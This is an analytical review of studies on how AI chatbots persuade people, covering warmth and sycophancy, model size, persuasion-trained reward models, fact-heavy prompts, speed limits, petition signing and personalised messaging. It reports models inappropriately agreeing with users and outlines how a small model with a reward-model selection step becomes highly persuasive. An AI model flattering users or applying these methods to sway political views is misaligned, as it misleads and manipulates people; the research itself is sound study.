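Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link between warmth and inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human conversation may learn to associate the two. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings in their training step, so the raters' influence would have to come from the original models' earlier training. The weak preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found make this second explanation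 somewhat less convincing but do not rule it out.

Rewarding kindness can also produce agreement when developers train a model by having an AI score its answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The researchers had selected values that were likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in commercial models.

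### The same words

Tone and content often appear in the same sentence. If a man believes that his colleagues are avoiding him, a chatbot might write, "That sounds painful, though they may just be busy." The sentence validates his feelings and disputes his interpretation. A researcher who scored it only for sympathy would miss the disagreement.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes affective from epistemic alignment. Affective alignment concerns tone, including emotional validation and hedging. Epistemic alignment concerns belief, including whether the model accepts the user's framing of a problem or gives up its own position. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same question with and without an invented description of the user, such as their age, employment and personality, and did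 not tell the models how to use it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged which of the two replies showed more of each quality. In the table, 50% means no difference, and a higher figure means the judge chose the personalised reply more often.

| Task | More validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's framing or position | Effect on the model's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
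| Giving personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% (framing) | Greater |
| Judging whether the user was in the wrong | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% (framing) | No clear change |
| Debating with the user as a peer | – | – | 70.4% (position) | Smaller |

When giving advice, the models used the user's personal details to offer another diagnosis of the problem, so they became gentler in tone and more challenging in substance. When making moral judgements, they softened their tone but blamed the user as readily as before. In debate, they became more open to the user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl tested neutral, irrelevant text on only one model. It had no such effect on that model, but a bare list of demographic facts did.

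A model can sound open to the other side in one reply without changing its position. In ten-round debates between two copies of the same model, giving the defending copy a description of its opponent did not by itself significantly increase how often it switched sides, but it switched significantly more often when the opponent used invented personal experience in its rebuttals.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role as adviser or peer. That is plausible, but they changed the measure as well as the role, assessing framing in the advice task and openness to a position in the debate. The advice and moral judgement tasks used the same measure, but the direction of the effect still differed between them. Personalisation therefore has no fixed effect on sycophancy that a researcher could subtract from a result.

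A single hedging phrase can count towards both dimensions. Kelley and Riedl class hedging as tone, but in the debate task they also treat it as evidence that a model is less confident in its argument. "You may have a point" could be politeness or a concession, and a judge who sees only the text may not be able to tell which.

Even researchers who try to isolate one persuasive feature have trouble doing so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write test messages from imaginary users, each built around one assigned tactic such as flattery, emotional pressure or an appeal to authority. Two automated judges, which were not told the assignments, both found the intended tactic in 75.7% of a sample of 210 messages, but both rated it the dominant tactic in only 23.3%. These messages were written as users, not chatbots, but an experimenter who instructs a chatbot to use only flattery would probably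 have the same problem.

### How users perceive the features

Readers can perceive one feature as another even when the two are separate in the text. Yazan and colleagues varied warmth and contextualisation independently in an experiment, giving only the warm assistants greetings, praise and emojis. Participants still rated the neutral assistant as warmer when it related its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies. Kim and Hur had earlier found that users who see a chatbot as personalised also see it as warm and competent. This may be because people take references to their own lives as a sign of interest in them.

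*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) investigated which impressions of a chatbot go together. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups, which the paper calls uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Excitement was more weakly related to both.

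Readers also rated chatbots instructed to agree with and flatter the user as more excited than those instructed to challenge the user, with averages of 3.93 and 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the second study. This could be a spillover in perception, or the flattering chatbots may have used livelier language. The conversations differed in too many ways to tell. Yazan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of spillover because their assistants followed a fixed template, and the contextualised one seemed warmer without any of the intended warmth cues.

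Perceived sycophancy also correlated with perceived empathy (0.32 and 0.24). A reader may interpret a chatbot's siding with the user as understanding. Kelley and Riedl raise the opposite possibility, that users mistake a very sympathetic reply for agreement even when a careful reading shows that it disagrees. If so, a model whose replies are independent may not seem so to users.

Readers do distinguish some of these features, though. Rehani and colleagues found that obsequiousness was almost unrelated to perceived empathy and correlated with lower trust, while excitement correlated with higher trust. An experiment that combined the two as "sycophancy" might find no effect on trust because their effects cancelled out. These correlations come from ratings by people who read someone else's conversation, so they are only a guide to what a chatbot's own users would feel.

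### What overlap does to an experiment

Suppose an experimenter turns on a chatbot's memory and participants' opinions move by four more points. If memory also made the chatbot agree with participants more, and that agreement produced three of the four points, then the greater relevance of its messages produced at most one. A company that wants to measure the total effect of its memory setting can still use the four-point figure, but that figure would overstate how much relevance persuades people.

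Yazan and colleagues suspect that some studies have credited personalisation with the effects of other factors. They point to work by Costello and colleagues, who identified personalisation as persuasive even though their chatbot personalised every treatment conversation. Without an unpersonalised chatbot for comparison, researchers cannot separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of the arguments.

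Overlap can also distort a 2×2 experiment. Suppose contextualisation adds four points and an impression of warmth adds three, with no interaction between them. If contextualisation also gives the full impression of warmth, the group with contextualisation alone gains seven points. The group with both features also gains seven, because the friendly greetings add nothing new. Starting from 50, the four groups finish at 50 with neither feature, 57 with contextualisation, 53 with warmth and 57 with both. The interaction formula gives 57 − 57 − 53 + 50 = −3. The experimenter would report that the features weaken each other, but the result is negative only because the group meant to receive contextualisation alone also received warmth.

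Researchers can detect this problem with a manipulation check, in which they ask participants whether they noticed the feature that was meant to change. The check is most informative when it also covers the features that were meant to stay constant. Yazan and colleagues asked everyone about both warmth and personalisation, and found that contextualisation had changed perceived warmth. Participants also gave the neutral assistants an average warmth rating of 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the "neutral" condition was only less warm, and the experiment could not show what happens when warmth is absent. However, participants answer these questions after the conversation, and may rate a chatbot more kindly because it has already convinced them. A check can also show that changing one feature altered how participants perceived another, without showing how much of the persuasive effect this caused.

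A model that can personalise freely may also choose better evidence for one person than for another, and the experimenter may then attribute the effect of the evidence to the personal references. Yazan and colleagues prevented this by writing the arguments in advance and using the same ones in all four conditions. Even so, contextualised answers were about 21 words longer than the others, and both contextualisation and warmth made the text easier to read. Statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effects of length and readability from those of contextualisation and warmth, because they changed together.

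An experiment that fixes the arguments can test whether personal framing persuades, but it also excludes the effect of a model choosing different facts for different people, as happens in real use. In the Princeton audit, memory seemed to affect political answers mainly by changing what ChatGPT emphasised.

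## How do model size, training, prompting and speed affect persuasion?

Researchers can vary a chatbot's size, training, instructions and speed more cleanly than its warmth or memory, because they can randomly assign participants to different models and instructions. Explaining the results is harder, because each of these choices can change many features of the replies at once.

Most of the evidence on size, training and instructions comes from three studies that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The studies involved 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions, ranging from healthcare to national security. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received personal information about the participant. Providing personal information added less than one point to the persuasive effect.

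### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training. The largest model, Grok-3, used roughly 60,000 times as much compute as the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B. Companies don't disclose the figures for many commercial models, so for those the researchers used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute went with a persuasive effect 1.59 points larger (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

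Extra effect in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

By this formula, doubling the compute adds about half a point, and multiplying it by a hundred adds 3.2 points. The most advanced models in the study had an effect of about 10.6 points, so a hundredfold increase in compute would make them only about 30% more persuasive.

Larger models may also persuade better because companies train them more carefully afterwards. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same basic training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute was still associated with an extra 1.83 points, so size itself seems to help. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the figure was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size therefore did not reliably predict which commercial model would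 persuade best.

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05), both of which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.50 points, more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. They could not observe what OpenAI had changed, so they could not identify which part of the training made the newer version more persuasive.

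### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion, in two ways. The simpler was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained open models to reproduce the chatbot's messages in 9,270 highly persuasive conversations selected from their first study.

The other method used a reward model that predicted changes in opinion instead of which answers people would like. The researchers used its scores to choose between replies and left the chatbot itself as it was. The method worked as follows:

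1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations for which they had measured the participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In each new conversation, whenever the participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored every draft in the light of the conversation so far.
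5. The participant saw only the draft with the highest score, and the process started again with their next message.

The open models had an effect of 7.3 points without the reward model, which added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A group with few resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model without access to a leading company's best model and without any safeguards that company might impose.

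Imitation added only 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain. The researchers tested imitation and the reward model in a 2×2 design and found no sign of an interaction. They don't explain why imitation added so little, but one plausible reason is that some conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so copying them teaches a model nothing useful about persuasion. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations to predict which ones would work.

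The reward model helped commercial models much less. It made no difference to them in the second study and added 0.80 points in the third. The average gain was 0.63 points over an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so choosing the best one adds less. Basic statistics support this, because the gain depends mostly on how much the drafts differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9, so writing more drafts helps only a little.

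These figures may understate what the method can do. The chatbot was instructed to use a single strategy in each conversation, so all its drafts used that strategy. A reward model that could choose between a story, a statistic and a question might find better replies.

### Telling a model how to argue

The instructions that an operator gives a model are called a prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each added a strategy:

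- **Information:** present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people like the participant.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from the UK Parliament.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to values that the participant already holds.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing.

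The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The information prompt worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% higher than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although both come from research on people persuading other people.

This is weak evidence against those strategies in general. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies may work better for a human speaker, for example because people see AI as less empathetic. Listening first also uses up part of a short conversation. The result shows only that these models were more persuasive when they focused on evidence than when they tried to use a psychological technique.

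### Information density as a common explanation

The reward model and the information prompt both led chatbots to make more factual claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that information density explains much of what they found.

GPT-4o picked out every checkable claim in more than 91,000 conversations, for a total of 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Prompts that led to more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

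The researchers then estimated how much of the variation between experimental conditions the number of claims could explain. They predicted each condition's average number of claims from its model, training, prompt and use of personal information, then used that number to predict participants' final opinions. They compared the result with a prediction that could draw on every difference between the conditions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between conditions, and for 75% among models with companies' own training. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

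These results don't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts, and a prompt changes much more than the number of claims. A chatbot told to present evidence may also write longer messages, keep to the subject and sound more confident, and any of these could explain why it persuades people. Causation could also run the other way, since participants who enjoy a conversation for some other reason may stay longer and give the chatbot time to make more claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise because the comparison involved only eight prompts. The estimate was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

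The study's figures suggest that the number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's effect. The reward model led open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the reward model added 2.32. For commercial models in the third study, extra claims would account for 0.10 of the 0.80 points by the same calculation. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or clearer explanations. Claim count better explains the effect of the information prompt, which raised the number of claims by 15 or more in some models.

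### Slowing the AI to human speed

A stronger test is to limit how much a chatbot can write and see whether it becomes less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2026 in a series of contests between AI and human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. All the models used the information prompt.

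Randomly chosen crowdworkers changed opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. The most persuasive human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who changed opinions by 8.3 points. Although the debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, the AI beat them by 6.0 points in the same experiment.

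The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back and giving the 43 who returned a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters achieved 9.7 points, but chance could explain the improvement, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

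The AI's natural advantage in speed is enormous. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. For the second intervention, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day:

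New limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new limit would then be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average down to 51 if the model complied. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words per message.

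The constraint removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, which fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns, about the same as the 6.5 for the unconstrained AI, but the number of factual claims in each one fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they learned by about 12 points each on a scale of 0 to 100. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between humans and AI.

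However, the cap changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. A long wait may make people lose interest, and a short message leaves less room to explain an argument, even if it contains the same number of facts. The cap also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would need to vary only their number, keeping length and delay constant. They could also test the effect of delay by holding back long messages for a minute and a half.

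One finding suggests that persuasiveness doesn't depend only on the number of claims. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made fewer than five in total. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or connected them better to what the other person had said. Across the 13 groups, persuasion also rose logarithmically with the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 made about as much difference as going from 20 to 40. The 0.30 points per claim is therefore at best an average, and a chatbot that already makes many claims would probably gain less from each new one.

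Speed might also persuade by leaving people less time to think of objections. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions formed with little thought should fade sooner, so if this explanation is right, AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this when they contacted participants again months later. AI's effect had fallen to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect to 5%. This comparison is rough, because the remaining human effect was only 0.4 points and could have been zero.

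### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of facts by telling some chatbots not to use them. The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. About 1,500 people took part in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics.

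In the election experiments, researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale of 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The main results compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, so they combine the influence of both.

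In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The clearest result came from Canada, where participants who talked to an ordinary chatbot in favour of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot favoured his opponent, Mark Carney. This difference was 6.9 points smaller when the chatbots could not use facts. Among people who talked to a pro-Poilievre chatbot, support for him rose by 7.2 points when the chatbot could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not.

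The sharp fall in support for Poilievre is not typical of all the vote-choice results. Withholding facts did not significantly change the effect on voting for Carney, or for either candidate in the first round of the Polish election. However, vote choice is a coarse measure, so it could have missed a real difference.

The comparison also has a design weakness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) argues that banning facts may make a model worse in general. If a voter asks what a candidate's housing policy would cost, a chatbot that cannot cite a figure has to dodge the question, and the voter may react to the evasion. The experiment can therefore show that chatbots persuade less well without facts, but not that adding more facts would help a chatbot that already has plenty.

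### Newer models respond differently

Chen and colleagues tested the information prompt on seven models from 2025, with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The others received an information prompt, which in the first experiment was the same one as in the *Science* study.

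The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
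| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok, harms GPT and has mixed effects on Gemini. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. In the first experiment, the drop for GPT-4.1 was larger than the margin of error of about three points, but the three gains were not. The second experiment's estimates for individual models are less precise. Averaged over all the models, the information prompt had no clear advantage in either experiment.

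The drop is surprising because the information prompt had made two GPT models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, especially more persuasive in the *Science* study. The two sets of experiments differed in country, issues and outcome measure, but those differences cannot explain why the same prompt made one model more persuasive and another less persuasive among Americans discussing the same two policies.

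To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the information prompt, models cited more sources and figures and appealed less to moral values, but conversations with more sources and figures did not produce larger changes in opinion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest link to opinion change, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. The instruction to concentrate on evidence may have displaced a strategy that was already working.

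That explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative only after the user has started to agree, in which case the call to action is a result of persuasion. A rating for sources and figures also differs from a count of claims, since a chatbot can make a dozen checkable claims without naming a source. These results therefore do not directly contradict the link between claims and persuasion, but they do show that an operator cannot rely on an information prompt to make every model more persuasive.

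### Changing minds and collecting signatures

All the results so far concern what people think or say they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, that also measured what people did. In them, 14,779 UK adults each talked with an AI model. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. In the control group, the conversation was about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

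The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, prompts that told the model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. However, these prompts increased signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased it by 20.6.

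Participants' own reports showed the same split between opinions and signing. In the first experiment, the chatbot versions that participants said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15, which chance could easily explain.

The researchers also examined whether the versions that changed opinions most also got the most signatures, and found no clear link. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate relationship remains possible. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment also had little variation in signing to explain, because all eight strategies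 increased it by between 16 and 24 points.

One reason for the split may be that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a reason to spend two minutes signing a petition. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

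Some kinds of information may still help to produce action. In their 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers whose firm had previously raised money for the charity. The experiment did not test the same AI with a different strategy, so the facts may not explain the difference.

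Every strategy in the petition study substantially increased signing, so the researchers, who paid their participants to talk to the chatbot, suggest that a campaign's main obstacle may be getting people to talk to its chatbot at all. In *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary of the *Science* study, the UK AI Security Institute similarly says it is unclear how far people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside an experiment.

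## How much does tailoring a message to the user add?

Experiments on tailoring AI-written messages to the user have found anything from a large effect to none. Many people feared that tailoring would be one of AI's main strengths as a persuader, because political campaigns already send different messages to different groups of voters, a practice known as microtargeting, and language models make it much cheaper by writing a new message for every person. Direct tests are scarce. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly used personalisation. The existing tests differ in what they tailored messages to and in what they compared them with.

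### Four kinds of information about a person

Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a charge on driving into a city centre. The table gives invented examples of how it might use what it knows about the user.

| What the model knows | What it might do | Why this might persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics: she is 70 and retired | Mention that the charge would pay for more daytime buses | The message seems relevant, so she pays attention |
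| Her stated view and reasons: she is against the charge because her daughter drives to night shifts | Explain that driving is free after 7 pm | It answers the objection she actually has |
| Personality: she is highly conscientious | Stress punctual buses and orderly streets | It appeals to something she values |
| Mood or bodily state: her heart rate has become less steady | Soften its tone or stop asking questions | It suits what she is ready to hear at that moment |

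According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, a message that matches someone's traits seems more relevant and may also lead them to relate it to themselves. Yazan and colleagues draw on an older distinction by Hawkins and colleagues between tailoring that mainly signals a message is meant for the recipient, which raises attention, and content matching, which addresses whatever is holding that particular person back.

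Making a message seem relevant to someone can get them to pay more attention to it, but that helps only if the argument is good. People who think an argument through, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion, may notice the flaws in a weak one, so making a weak argument seem relevant could backfire. Answering someone's real objection is a more dependable advantage, but a chatbot can often learn the objection by asking, without knowing anything about the person beforehand.

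### Debating with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for a sizeable effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people in the US took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

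Compared with human opponents who had no personal information, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The corresponding percentage increase in the number of people persuaded is smaller. If 40 people in 100 would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the figure implies about 55 would do so after debating GPT-4.

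The 81.2% increase also combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human opponent with an AI and giving that opponent personal information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with human opponents, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the information therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

The original paper reported this gain as statistically significant (p = .04), but the calculation contained an error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues give a p-value of .07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the personal information may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds. They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone.

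Other researchers often misquote the larger figure. *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes models as about 80% more persuasive when given their opponent's demographics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, presents 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and cites it as evidence of a consensus. Both papers attribute to tailoring the whole difference between an AI with personal data and a human without it.

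It is unclear how the information helped, if it did. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without it, and suspect that GPT-4 chose different issues to raise. The format was also unusual because participants were told which side to defend. In every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, they tended to move further towards that side. GPT-4 therefore also had to counter the effect of participants' own arguments on themselves, which is smaller in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

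### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages tailored to psychological traits instead of demographics. Across the studies, 1,788 people responded to messages that earlier OpenAI models had written about products, exercise and climate policy. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". Participants indicated on an 11-point scale which ad in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test.

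Participants' preference for the advertisement written for extraverts rose by 0.40 standard deviations with each standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, but matching on agreeableness had no clear effect. In a repeat of the test with 471 people instead of 120, the three effects shrank to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20. They persisted when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

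Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a similar pattern with real political advertisements from Facebook. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its language more closely matched their own openness to experience.

These studies show that people can prefer messages that fit their personality, but they can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds. The iPhone studies also compared an advertisement for people like the participant with one for people unlike them, but included no good general advertisement. The results could therefore mean that the matching version was especially attractive or that the other one put people off.

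### Tailored, generic and wrongly tailored appeals

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, separated these two possibilities by testing all three kinds of message. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, each person saw six short posts for cancer research charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one post that suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, one that suited a very different person, and one that was generic.

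In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts did worse. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over a generic post was statistically significant but came to only about a quarter of a cent. Since all six posts competed for the same bonus, some of that gain may have been money moved from one charity to another.

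Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why only the second found a gain. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. The human posts may therefore have contributed much of the gain, although the effect of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

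Participants' ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts support this suspicion. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of tailored posts at an average of 4.93 out of 7 and generic posts at 4.94, but wrongly tailored posts at only 4.55. Correctly tailored posts therefore scored higher than wrongly tailored ones only because wrong tailoring lowered the ratings. If the same is true of personality, the preferences in the iPhone studies overstate how much a matched advertisement would gain over a good generic one.

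### Small effects in political conversations

The most precise estimate comes from the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information:

- **In the prompt:** the chatbot received the participant's opening rating of the issue and their written reasons for it.
- **In training:** the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine further facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
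- **In the choice of reply:** the reward model that chose between drafts also received this information.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. The average version of the chatbot changed opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that effect. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation did.

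The narrow interval makes this much stronger evidence than an ordinary null result, because it rules out a large average benefit from these methods, at least for British political issues. Tailoring could still add more for particular people, or when it uses other kinds of information, such as personality test results, which none of these methods used.

Lin and colleagues' election experiments show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalisation. In the early experiments, every chatbot had personal information about the participant. According to Yazan and colleagues, an analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but a later experiment with an unpersonalised comparison group found no significant difference. The earlier result may have arisen because participants who revealed more about themselves were also more open to persuasion,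 so the chatbots personalised most with the people who were easiest to persuade.

The later test took place before Poland's 2025 presidential election. The ordinary chatbot received the participant's preferred candidate, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about and what they had written about it. The unpersonalised chatbot received none of this and was instructed to use only arguments for a general audience, whatever the participant said. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chatbots' effects on people's choice of candidate. But the experiment split about 2,100 participants among four kinds of chatbot and two candidates, so it could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

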